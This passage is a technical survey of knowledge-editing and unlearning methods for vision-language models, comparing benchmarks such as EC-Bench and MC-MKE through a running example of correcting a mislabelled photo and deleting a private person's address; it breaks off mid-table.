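*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to guarantee that old facts are protected. It collects the keys K₀ of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Any update of the form ΔP satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, so every key in K₀ produces exactly the same output as before. The method then looks for the best edit among such updates.

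Suppose the maintainer in the example protects the key (0.8, 0.6) because it belongs to Ines Korda. Without a regularisation term, the row that multiplies the change goes from (1, 0) to (1, −1.33). The edited key still gets 100% of the change, and Korda's key gets 0%. But protecting one direction makes the update larger in others. A key at (0.8, −0.6), for example, would have received 80% of the change and now receives 160%.

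In practice, the guarantee is also only approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat everything up to 0.01 as zero. It also covers only what K₀ represents. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model gave the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but its score on closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results with the original code. They then tried newer text-only families (Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3) and found the advantage uneven. They attribute this to assumptions about the architecture. Phi-3, for instance, fuses matrices that the released code expects to be separate. Keys from Wikipedia sentences also do not protect what a model knows about faces in photos, so a maintainer would have to add keys from images.

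### Keeping the correction outside the weights

SERAC, also from Mitchell and colleagues, stores corrections as examples and adds two small models alongside the original. One, a scope classifier, estimates whether a new question falls under a stored correction. If it does, the other answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers as before.

SERAC relies on a classifier to decide when a correction applies. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, Pan, Fan and colleagues tested SERAC on MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model from 2023, and found text locality of 97.5% but image locality of 14.2%. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute SERAC's poor image locality to retrieval that relies on text. The question "Who is this?" has the same wording for every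 portrait, so a classifier that compares only questions would apply the Mara Lind correction to all of them.

IKE puts the correction into the prompt, which gives worked examples, then the new fact, then the user's question. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and others leave an unrelated answer unchanged. Together they are meant to show the model when to use the new fact, but it often misjudges this. On LLaVA-1.5, Shi and colleagues measured 91.4% reliability for IKE but only 51.1% image locality.

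Wang and colleagues therefore add a scope check that uses the image as well as the text. Their method, VICE, stores the photo, the question, the new answer and a short written description of the relevant visual evidence. It compares each incoming photo and question with the stored ones, and adds the correction to the prompt only if the similarity reaches a threshold. On LLaVA-1.5, a threshold of 0.50 gave 98.4% image generality and 75.0% image locality. At 0.65, generality was 96.9% and locality 97.2%, and at 0.85 generality dropped to 65.3%. The rank-one edit has the same trade-off, but the memory has an advantage because the maintainer can adjust the threshold or retrain the scope check, whereas the model fixes the overlap between two keys. Without the worked examples, the model gave the corrected answer in only 32% of cases.

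### What a photograph changes

ROME can look up a subject by one key because a name always ends in the same token. A photo of a face instead fills hundreds of positions, and the vectors there change with the pose, the light and the rest of the picture, so each photo of Mara Lind gives a different key. An edit computed from one photo may attach the new name to the office behind her.

Wang and colleagues tested for this with pictures of birds. They corrected 500 wrong answers about whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird, then showed the model a different picture of the same species. After edits with LiveEdit, a method that adjusts the model's internal states, the model classified land birds correctly 96.2% of the time against a land background and 67.7% of the time against water. With VICE, the figures were 93.7% and 96.2%. A later section describes another remedy, which is to train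 the edit on altered copies of the input.

The standard benchmarks cover this problem only in part. MMEdit has two parts, both built from a model's own mistakes. E-VQA corrects answers to questions about images (6,346 training and 2,093 test examples), and E-IC corrects image captions (2,849 and 1,000). MMEdit tests locality with general-knowledge questions from separate datasets. Ma and colleagues object that such questions are too far from the edit to detect nearby damage, since a model that has just learned to answer "parrot" might give that answer for a gorilla it used to recognise. VLKEB, a later benchmark, adds a portability score, which measures whether the model can use the edited knowledge in related questions. Its edits are counterfactual, replacing a true label with a plausible false one. This means every model can be given the same test, but it is an odd way to test correcting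 a mistake, because once pictures of one thing carry the name of another, there is no clear right answer for genuine pictures of the second.

DualEdit, by Shi and colleagues, starts from the observation that text and image vectors matter most at different layers. They tried edits at a range of layers and settled on layer 16 for the text positions and layer 19 for the image positions. At each of the two they insert an adapter, which they train once, for about a day on two H100 processors. To make a correction, they run the model on the photo, question and new answer and use the resulting internal vectors hₑ. When a new input arrives, a gate compares its last-token vector with that of the stored correction. If the cosine similarity is above a threshold (0.6 for LLaVA-1.5), each adapter replaces the vectors h at its positions with a mixture drawn from the correction:

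ĥ = softmax(hW₁(hₑW₂)ᵀ) hₑW₃

Otherwise the model runs unchanged. On E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5, DualEdit reached 96.9% reliability, 96.2% image generality and 99.6% image locality, while MEND scored 92.3%, 92.1% and 81.1%. With BLIP-2, another model from 2023, the gate raised image locality from 72.0% to 99.9%. Editing vectors at both text and image positions improved reliability only slightly on questions (98.3%, against 97.8% for text positions alone) but more on captions (96.9%, against 82.6% for text positions alone and 94.0% for image positions alone). However, the gate has only been tested on separating corrections from MMEdit's distant questions. A photo of Ines Korda with the question "Who is this?" would be much harder.

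UniKE, the method of Pan and colleagues, combines an edit inside the network with a memory outside it. An MLP already works as a set of keys and values, and a prompt can take the same form. When attention runs over added material and the original input together, its output for the original positions is

αh_input + (1 − α)h_know

where h_input is what attention over the input alone would give, h_know is what attention over the added material would give, and α is the share of attention that stays on the input. A worked example in the prompt thus acts as a stored vector that shifts the model's internal state. UniKE skips the prompt and adds such vectors directly, choosing the 40 nearest from a store built on more than 15,000 questions the model had got wrong. It also adds ten new key-value pairs to the MLPs of the last four layers to hold the correction. The less relevant the retrieved vectors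 are, the less they are meant to count (the printed formula has this weighting the wrong way round, but the text is clear about the intention).

The two parts have opposite weaknesses, as tests on E-VQA with MiniGPT-4 show:

| Version | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| New key-value pairs only | 67.4% | 83.1% |
| External vectors only | 93.3% | 30.5% |
| New pairs plus ordinary IKE prompts | 71.8% | 50.1% |
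| New pairs plus external vectors | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Full UniKE | 92.8% | 88.8% |

Most of the gain comes from putting both memories in the same form. The full version adds the relevance weighting and shifts the new values in a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

These numbers are best compared within a paper, because results for the same baseline can differ between papers by more than most of the gains reported for new methods over old ones. For fine-tuning the last layer of BLIP-2 on E-VQA, Shi and colleagues report 24.9% reliability and Pan and colleagues report 58.7%. For MEND's image locality on the same model and benchmark, they report 65.2% and 96.6%, respectively.

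### Results on newer models

BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 all date from 2023, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, edited Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, two open model families from 2025. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, covers cultural items such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They corrected only mistakes the models had actually made, one at a time, and tested image generality on a real photo of another example of the item. Their image locality test is stricter than MMEdit's because its questions and pictures resemble the edit. The comparison adds two methods not covered above. GRACE stores a corrected internal state and uses it when a new input produces nearly the same state as the edited input did. WISE keeps an edited set of weights alongside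 the original and chooses between them for each input, based on its text (WISE-T) or its image (WISE-V).

For the 864 corrections to Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| Method | Original weights | Reliability | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the projector | Changed | 98.7% | 22.6% | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last backbone layer | Changed | 100.0% | 70.3% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
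| MEND | Changed | 93.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| IKE | Kept | 96.8% | 96.4% | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| GRACE | Kept | 100.0% | 6.4% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| WISE-T | Kept, with an edited set | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 57.4% |
| WISE-V | Kept, with an edited set | 86.6% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 79.8% |

Every method can correct the model on the photo it was given. But IKE applies corrections too broadly, almost everywhere, while GRACE rarely applies them beyond the original photo. MEND comes closest to doing well on both image scores, though its image generality on Gemma 3 12B was only 62.7%, about the same as for fine-tuning the last layer.

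The first two rows compare editing the vision side with editing the language side. Changing the projector does not affect text-only answers, so 93.6% is presumably the highest text locality the scoring allows. But in all three models tested, fine-tuning the projector did worse on both image scores than fine-tuning the last backbone layer. This favours editing the language side for Mara Lind's photo, at some risk to text-only answers. Which layer to edit is still unclear, because an edit near the output may change only the name. The next section covers tests for that failure.

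The comparison leaves out DualEdit, UniKE, SERAC and all the closed-form edits. It gives maintainers of current models direct evidence only for fine-tuning, MEND and some of the memory methods, so they have to test the others before relying on them.

### Correcting and deleting

Fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite weights, unless the maintainer stores the change as a separate adapter. SERAC, IKE, VICE, GRACE and DualEdit leave the original weights unchanged. WISE and UniKE in effect do the same, since they add new parameters beside the old ones.

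Like a separate adapter, methods that keep the original weights suit corrections but not deletions, because the maintainer can easily undo the change and so can anyone else who has the weights. A memory can also create a new privacy problem. For example, VICE has to store Mara Lind's photo with her name to recognise when its correction applies.

Deleting her address therefore requires overwriting weights, but that may not be enough. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits work in only one direction, because a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. If an edit changes only the answer to "Where does Mara Lind live?", the model could still output her name when asked who lives at her address.

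## Checking that a correction changed recognition and not only the name

Suppose that after the maintainer's correction, the model answers "Mara Lind" when asked who the photo shows. Somebody then asks, without a photo, "What is Ines Korda's full name?", and the model again answers "Mara Lind". The edit has given a false name to Ines Korda, who had nothing to do with the request. Wu and colleagues call this failure entity identity confusion. It occurs when an edit changes an image's identity from entity A to entity B, and the model then answers a text-only question about A's identity with B, though it answered with A before the edit.

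The usual scores don't show whether a correction changed recognition or only the name. Reliability and generality tests check whether the model correctly names the person in a picture, so it passes however it produces the name. Text locality tests use deliberately unrelated questions, so none of them are about Korda.

### Three links to test

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, EC-Bench, from 1,545 edits in VLKEB. All are counterfactual. In one of them, a photo of the actor Jack Webb gets the name of another actor, Joseph Cotten. EC-Bench then tests three links:

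- **A false link from the old entity to the new one.** The text-only question is "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", and the answer "Joseph Cotten" counts as confusion.
- **The old binding.** With the photo, the model must choose the role this man is best known for: A, Joe Friday (Webb's), or B, Holly Martins (Cotten's). Answer A suggests that the photo still leads to Webb. Asking for the name would not reveal this, because a model could recognise Webb and have learned to call him Cotten.
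- **The new binding.** With the photo, an open question asks for a fact about Cotten, such as where he died.

After a clean edit, confusion stays at the unedited model's level, the old-binding score falls and the new-binding score rises. The results for LLaVA-1.5 look different. (KE is a forerunner of MEND that also trains a network to produce the weight update.)

| Method | Edit success | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Locality, similar images |
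|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, last backbone layer | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 | 16.3 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 14.4 |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |

The first row needs explaining, since an unedited model has no reason to call Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten". The score counts tokens rather than whole answers. At each position the model receives the correct preceding tokens and has to predict the next one:

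score = (1/L) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ = yₜ], where ŷₜ is the model's top choice given y₁ … yₜ₋₁

If the tokeniser splits the name into "Joseph", "Cot" and "ten", a model that would never produce the name unprompted can still complete "Joseph Cot" with "ten" and score 33%. So 26.1 does not mean that the unedited model confuses a quarter of the people. The same scoring raises the baselines for edit success and the new binding, and some new-binding answers are also easy to guess (Los Angeles is a likely place for a Hollywood actor to have died). The old-binding baseline is high because the unedited model usually recognises the photo. But the design is flawed because the old answer is always option A, so a model that tends to choose A would score well without recognising anybody.

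The change from the first row is therefore what matters. MEND succeeds on 99.0% of edits by this measure, yet confusion rises by 96% of the gap between its baseline and 100, and the two binding scores hardly change. The model gives the photo a new name but answers other questions about it as before. MEND also raises confusion on the other three models tested, from 31.8 to 94.2 on MiniGPT-4, from 24.7 to 68.8 on Qwen-VL and from 28.3 to 78.4 on mPLUG-Owl2. All four models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have run the test on current ones.

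As further evidence, Wu and colleagues cite new-binding scores that are lower than old-binding scores. That comparison is unreliable because one test is a choice between two letters and the other is an open question, and the unedited model already scores 92.2 on one and 40.4 on the other. The pattern also doesn't hold for IKE or projector fine-tuning, which both score higher on the new binding than on the old. IKE probably does well because it puts the new name in the prompt as text, so the model can look up facts about it in the ordinary way.

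### Moving the edit towards the image

Fine-tuning the projector leaves the confusion score at exactly 26.1 because text-only questions bypass the projector. On all four models, vision-side fine-tuning gives the same confusion score as the baseline. This is a real protection for Ines Korda, but it doesn't show whether the edit changed recognition.

The binding scores do bear on that, and on LLaVA they look fairly good, with the old binding down to 51.2 and the new one up to 54.6. But image locality is only 18.8, as mentioned earlier, because a projector that has learned to map one photo to Mara Lind also changes what the backbone receives from photos of other women. On Qwen-VL, a vision-side edit cuts the old binding from 72.6 to 35.0, but the new binding barely moves (31.7 to 32.1) and image locality drops to 4.0. These results suggest that the edit damaged the model's vision rather than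 correcting it.

A compromise is to edit the backbone, but early. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA one layer at a time and found that confusion rises with depth. It stays low over the first few layers, climbs through the middle and approaches 100 near the output. MEND shows the same tendency:

| Edit on LLaVA-1.5 | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
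| None | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 80.5 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 59.3 | 24.3 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 |

The proposed explanation assumes that recall has two stages, in which the model first recognizes an entity and then retrieves facts about it. An edit made before recognition can change which entity the model recognizes, but a later edit can only change what the model says about that entity, most easily by attaching the new name to the old entity. On this reading, the curve bends at the layer where the model forms its representation of the entity.

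The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. "Early" means layer 5 for fine-tuning but layers 15–17, about halfway through the network, for MEND. If entities form as late in LLaVA as Venhoff and colleagues found, both edits could count as early, but if the first few layers are decisive, as Basu and colleagues found, even layer 5 is late. Part of the curve may also reflect a more general effect, because fine-tuning layer 31 disturbs text answers overall (text locality is 59.3, against 80.5 for layer 5), which may account for some of the confusion.

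The difference matters for models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which already represent the entity in the first backbone layers. If the two-stage account is right, little or nothing in their backbone comes before recognition, so the advice to edit early layers would mean editing the vision side, where edits have poor locality.

Early editing is also incomplete on LLaVA itself. MEND at layers 15–17 leaves the old binding intact and raises the new one only 3.5 points above the baseline. Fine-tuning at layer 5 does better on both measures but still adds 19 points of confusion. Early edits also fail more often on MiniGPT-4, where success falls from 100.0% to 82.2% for fine-tuning and from 99.4% to 87.2% for MEND.

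### Does the model still recognise the old person?

Wu and colleagues infer from these scores that the edited model still recognizes the photo as the old entity and then uses a shortcut from that entity to the new name. In the running example, the model would go from the photo to Ines Korda and then from Korda to "Mara Lind". The evidence is stronger for one of these two claims than for the other.

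Late edits leave the old recognition intact almost by definition. MEND changes layers 29–31 of LLaVA's 32 (counting from 0), and fine-tuning changes only layer 31. Given the same photo and question, the edited model computes exactly what the original did in all earlier layers. A classifier that could detect "Korda" from layer 25 would still detect it with the same confidence. As an earlier section described, the identity has moved out of the image positions by about layer 20, so these edits are too late to affect recognition.

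Edits to the projector or the early layers are different because they alter the internal states on which recognition depends. The direct test would be to train a classifier to tell Lind from Korda using those states, and to apply it before and after the edit. Wu and colleagues report only answers. Such a classifier ought to be feasible, since Vo and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the image vectors of four models to separate entities the model recognised from those it did not, and the layer 8 version averaged 85.4 out of 100. That task is easier, though, because the classifier only has to detect whether the model recognises an entity, not which one it is.

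The shortcut is less certain, because confusion would also appear if the edit had tied the new name to a type of question. EC-Bench creates its text questions by inserting the old name into the edit's own question, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" An edited model might answer "Joseph Cotten" to anything that begins "Who is the actor". Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* that text-only models do this. For example, they edited GPT-J to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then asked who founded Amazon. Over many such edits, the average probability of the edited answer to the question about the other subject rose from 0.3% to 13.3% after MEND and to 56.5% after fine-tuning. It was only 2.5% after ROME, but ROME overfitted to the subject instead, and the edited answer had a probability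 of 54.2% on questions like "When was Microsoft founded?"

EC-Bench has no such control, although it shares three authors with that earlier study and the control is easy to run. If the model calls Korda "Mara Lind" but names every other woman correctly, there is a false link between the two. If it calls all of them "Mara Lind", the edit has become tied to the question. At least one of EC-Bench's results does not fit the shortcut account. On MiniGPT-4, KE raises confusion from 31.8 to 89.9 while the old binding falls from 73.0 to 25.7. If the model no longer connects the photo with Webb, it can't be reaching Cotten's name through him.

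### What linked questions can and cannot show

The two binding tests use multi-hop questions, where the model must find an intermediate answer (who is in the photo) before it can find the final one (what role that person played). If the corrected photo of Mara Lind still leads the model to a fact that is true only of Korda, users will get wrong answers whatever the internal mechanism. If the model fails to give a fact about Lind, the result is harder to interpret, because the photo may be badly bound to her or the model may be unable to use edited knowledge in a later reasoning step.

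The second possibility is serious because text-only models have the same weakness. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, found that most editing methods scored near-perfectly on single real-world updates but did much worse than the unedited model when a question needed the update as one step. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured the steps separately. They used ROME on GPT-J to change facts such as which building is the tallest in the world, then asked which country the tallest building is in. With the edit at layer 5, the model answered the edited step correctly in 92.5% of cases and the unedited second step in 90.8%. If it could reliably combine the two steps, it should have answered about 84% of the two-step questions correctly. It answered 28.3% correctly, and 3.3% with the edit at layer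 20.

Two-step answers fail partly because a first step stored in a late layer arrives after the layers that hold the second step, and partly because the edited answer is too strong. When He and colleagues removed the edited answer from the candidate answers, the number of correct two-step answers after a layer-5 edit rose from 85 to 121. They also wrote the same fact into six layers at once, which roughly doubled average two-step accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%, but reduced the share of neighbouring facts that survived from 76.3% to 17.0%.

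None of this involves images. A low new-binding score on EC-Bench is therefore to be expected even from an edit that changed recognition. EC-Bench takes its new-binding test from the portability questions in *VLKEB* (2024), which had already reported unsatisfactory results on them. Wu and colleagues suggest that multi-hop reasoning may be as hard with images as without. The old-binding scores are stronger evidence, subject to the problem with option A. A further reservation about both scores is that EC-Bench's edits are counterfactual, so the photo really does look like the old person. Where the old name was a mistake, as with Mara Lind's photo, the old binding may be weaker and easier to displace.

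Letting the model reason in writing changes what the test measures. Edited models in *MQuAKE* did substantially better when they worked step by step, and Venhoff and colleagues saw a similar gain on photo questions in unedited models (from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point). A model that first writes "This is Mara Lind" can then look up facts from the written name. This helps users, but it also lets an edit that changed only the name pass the test. To find out whether recognition changed, the maintainer has to ask for the answer without any written reasoning.

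### Recognition errors and fact errors

Zhang and colleagues designed MC-MKE to separate recognition errors from factual errors, which removes one of the doubts about EC-Bench. It has 920 test edits that change whom or what an image shows, and 982 that change a fact. Another 982 change the answer to a question about a photo and give a reason, such as a footballer's transfer, from which the model should infer that the fact changed and not the person shown. After each edit, a consistency score tests whether recognition and fact still combine correctly. For example, if the model learns that a player in a photo is Messi and not Mac Allister, its answer about the player's club should change from Liverpool to Miami.

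The selection of examples makes this a fairer test. An entity could serve as the new name only if three unedited models had recognised it in a photo, answered the question about it in text, and answered the same question from the photo. For example, they could already answer "Miami" from a real picture of Messi. Because the models knew the fact and could link images to facts before editing, an edited model that fails on the corrected picture either still has the old binding or makes poor use of anything an edit has written.

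The results for fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, depend heavily on where the edit goes:

| What the edit corrects | Part fine-tuned | Reliability | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Projector | 99.7% | 83.2% | 43.6% |
| Recognition | Last backbone layer | 100.0% | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| Fact | Projector | 99.7% | 67.9% | 12.0% |
| Fact | Last backbone layer | 100.0% | 2.8% | 98.8% |

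Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to edit the part of the model that corresponds to the error, which is the vision side for recognition and the language side for facts. The recognition rows and the results on two older models support this. The 98.8% for facts is much weaker evidence. After a fact edit, the consistency question has the same answer as the edit, so a model that repeats the new answer to everything gets a perfect score, and the 2.8% locality suggests that this model gives the new answer to almost everything. The consistency question requires a different answer from the one the model was trained to give only after a recognition edit.

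The projector's locality of 83.2% on MC-MKE is also far higher than the 18.8 on EC-Bench, but the two results come from different models and different questions. MC-MKE draws its locality examples at random from other entities, whereas EC-Bench uses images that resemble the edited one. When the edit concerns a face, the main worry is its effect on similar images.

### Checking Mara Lind's photo

Suppose Korda is a cellist and Lind is an architect. The maintainer should ask the model every question below before and after the edit, and read the full answers instead of scoring tokens.

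1. **Confirm that the model knows the facts.** Ask in text what each woman does for a living. If the model does not know that Lind is an architect, step 4 needs another fact.
2. **Test the name.** Show the edited photo and several other photos of Lind, and ask who it is.
3. **Test for confusion without a photo.** Ask for Ines Korda's full name, then ask the same question about a few unrelated women. A wrong answer for Korda alone points to a false link, and wrong answers for everyone point to an edit that has attached itself to the question.
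4. **Test what the photo leads to.** Show Lind's photo, ask for this woman's profession and allow no written reasoning. "Cellist" means that the old binding is still at work. "Architect" is the result to hope for, provided that the model does not give it for every portrait. If the answer is vague, offer the two professions as options A and B, then swap them and ask again.
5. **Test the neighbours.** Show genuine photos of Korda and of women who resemble Lind. Their names and professions should be the same as before the edit.
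6. **Repeat the address test.** Ask where the woman in the photo lives, this time with written reasoning allowed, because the photo now gives a stranger the name to look up.

If step 3 or step 4 fails, the maintainer should undo the edit and try an earlier layer or the projector instead of training the same layer for longer. The maintainer should then check step 5 most closely.

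## Removing a fact by editing the answer into a refusal

Suppose the corrected model now recognises Mara Lind in her photo and, when asked where this woman lives, gives her address. The maintainer already has a tool that replaces one answer with another, so changing the address to "I don't know" would take one more edit and no separate unlearning method. Whether that edit counts as removing the address depends on which of the goals described earlier the maintainer has chosen.

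### The argument, premise by premise

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Unlearning a fact means that the model no longer gives the old answer y to the questions in scope, f(x; θ′) ≠ y, and answers all other questions as before.
2. A refusal counts as an empty answer, ∅, because a well-trained model admits ignorance of things it never learned.
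3. An editing method can attach any chosen answer to a question, including ∅.

An edit that achieves f(x; θ′) = ∅ therefore unlearns the fact, since a model that answers "I don't know" does not give the address. This is enough for suppression, provided that the edit works for every wording and every photo that could bring up the address.

Premise 1 is false for the stronger goals. Concept removal requires the changed model to match one that never learned the address, including in its internal states, which a condition on answers does not constrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT remained accessible in the model's hidden states and through reworded questions. A refusal about the address also does not remove the influence of Lind's photos on the weights, or the link between her face and her name. Li and colleagues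 write that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining without the forget set, but their premises do not show that editing an answer into a refusal achieves this.

Premise 2 is also doubtful for vision-language models. As an earlier section described, a model shown pictures of private people it had never seen tended to answer "man" or a wrong name. If a model invents a plausible address for every other stranger and declines only for Mara Lind, the refusal reveals that somebody asked to have her data removed.

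### The test on language models

Li and colleagues tested the idea on text-only models, using facts learned in pretraining and fictional facts. For the pretraining facts, they used 217 questions about authors and other world knowledge, of which the model had to forget 40. For the fictional facts, they fine-tuned the model on 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts until it answered them perfectly, then had it forget 20.

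Their main score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the true answer is "14 Harbour Street" and the model outputs "Harbour Street", the score is 0.67. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set. The score cannot distinguish a refusal from nonsense, since both usually score close to zero.

The comparison includes methods that train against the old answers. Gradient ascent does only this, while gradient difference also trains on the retain set. A baseline labelled DPO uses refusals too. Its loss, as printed, trains the model to say "I don't know" on the forget set and to give the right answers on the retain set. So the test compares ways of changing the weights more than it compares refusals with other targets. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

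| Method | World facts, forget | Same, reworded | World facts, retain | Contracts, forget | Contracts, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
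| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Before any change, the model scored 0.82 on world facts and 1.00 on contracts. Gradient ascent, ROME and MEMIT reach low forget scores on world facts by breaking the model. AlphaEdit keeps its update away from directions used by a sample of Wikipedia facts, and it gives the best balance on world facts between forgetting and keeping the model usable. It also holds up best under rewording among the methods that leave the model usable.

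The order reverses on the contracts. AlphaEdit removes the 20 facts but also most of what the model knew about other contracts. With 40 facts to forget, its retain score falls to 0.01 on contracts but is still 0.73 on world facts. Li and colleagues suggest that models hold pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in different ways. A simpler explanation is that the contracts resemble one another and AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample does not protect them. A company that fine-tuned its model on customer records would have the same problem.

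The results also vary with the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit had a forget score of 0.52 on world facts, meaning the model still produced about half of each forgotten answer, and a retain score of 0.85. On Mistral-7B, WISE lowered the forget score to 0.05 but also reduced the retain score from about 0.86 to 0.13.

WISE and GRACE were developed for making many edits over a model's lifetime. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes WISE as spreading its edits over separate parts of its added memory, called shards, and merging them before use. GRACE had no effect on the contracts, even on the exact questions it was supposed to block. Both methods leave the original weights intact, so anyone with the files can undo the deletion, as with other corrections stored separately.

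### Merging questions and writing better refusals

ROME and MEMIT fail in the table because dozens of edits shift the weights too far. Removing facts can take fewer edits than correcting them, because many questions can share one refusal. Li and colleagues joined several forget questions into one long query and edited the model to answer it with a single refusal. For 80 facts in groups of five, that means 16 edits instead of 80. They scored each method by adding the retain score to one minus the forget score, so 2 is perfect and 1 means the model forgot either nothing or everything. With merged questions, ROME reached 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit without merging (1.64) and slightly above gradient difference (1.60). Larger groups worked less well, because it is harder to edit the model to refuse a longer query.

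The wording of the refusal also matters. When AlphaEdit was used to replace answers with a stock phrase, the model sometimes produced stray words such as "times". Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusals before the edit. They showed it three examples, including "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter", and asked for a similar reply to each forget question. Using these replies as targets improved forgetting on reworded questions for both AlphaEdit and WISE. Twenty volunteers also found that these refusals fitted the questions better. They rated AlphaEdit's answers as more trustworthy than before and WISE's as slightly less trustworthy.

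The volunteers could judge only whether an answer misled them about the world. They could not tell whether "I have no knowledge" was true of the model. When the question is about a photo, a refusal that repeats the person's name could also do harm. If a stranger uploads Mara Lind's picture and the model replies "I don't know where Mara Lind lives", the stranger has learned her name.

### Whether the old answer is still likely

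Li and colleagues also report a probability score, which their main text defines as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. On the 40 world facts, AlphaEdit and GRACE both score 0.35, although the GRACE model still gives most of the answers and the AlphaEdit model gives almost none. Taken at face value, this means that AlphaEdit only suppressed the true answer, making the model refuse while leaving the answer as likely as before.

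However, the score can't be measuring that. MEMIT scores 0.82 on the same questions, yet the correct tokens almost never appear among its 100 most likely candidates, and a token outside the top 100 must have a probability below 1%. An appendix defines the score for a "model-generated answer", so it may measure how confident the model is in whatever it produces, which can be very high even when a broken model produces nonsense.

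The rankings are more useful. Correct tokens are in the top 100 in 5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 22% after GRACE, so on this model AlphaEdit does more than place a refusal just above the old answer. But the rankings describe only the model's final output. A later section covers tests of whether earlier layers still hold the address.

### Removing the old answer from a layer

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's response to the forgotten question towards the end-of-text token, so the model should return nothing instead of a refusal. It also forces the edited layer's output to be orthogonal to what the layer used to produce for the forgotten facts.

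In the notation of the earlier section on editing, an MLP matrix W turns a key k into a value Wk. Let the columns of M_f be the old values of the facts to forget, and let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis for the space they span. The new matrix is

W′ = PDW, with P = I − VVᵀ

P removes every component in that space, so M_fᵀW′ = 0. This leaves D free to be chosen by a least-squares formula, which balances moving the forgotten keys towards the end-of-text value against keeping the values of 100,000 sampled Wikipedia entries unchanged.

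Because P multiplies the whole matrix, it affects every input. Suppose the old value for Lind's address is (1, 0). After the edit, the layer can only produce multiples of (0, 1), so a fact about Ines Korda with the value (0.8, 0.6) loses its first coordinate, whatever D is. Deleting 50 directions out of several thousand does little damage, but deleting 1,000 may do a lot. For large forget sets, Lin and colleagues use a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, which adds an update to W by gradient descent, protects the sampled keys as AlphaEdit does, and penalises overlap with the old values rather than ruling it out.

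They tested this variant on 1,000 CounterFact statements with Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model:

| Method | Probability of old answer | Same, reworded | Accuracy on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| ROME | 21.9% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
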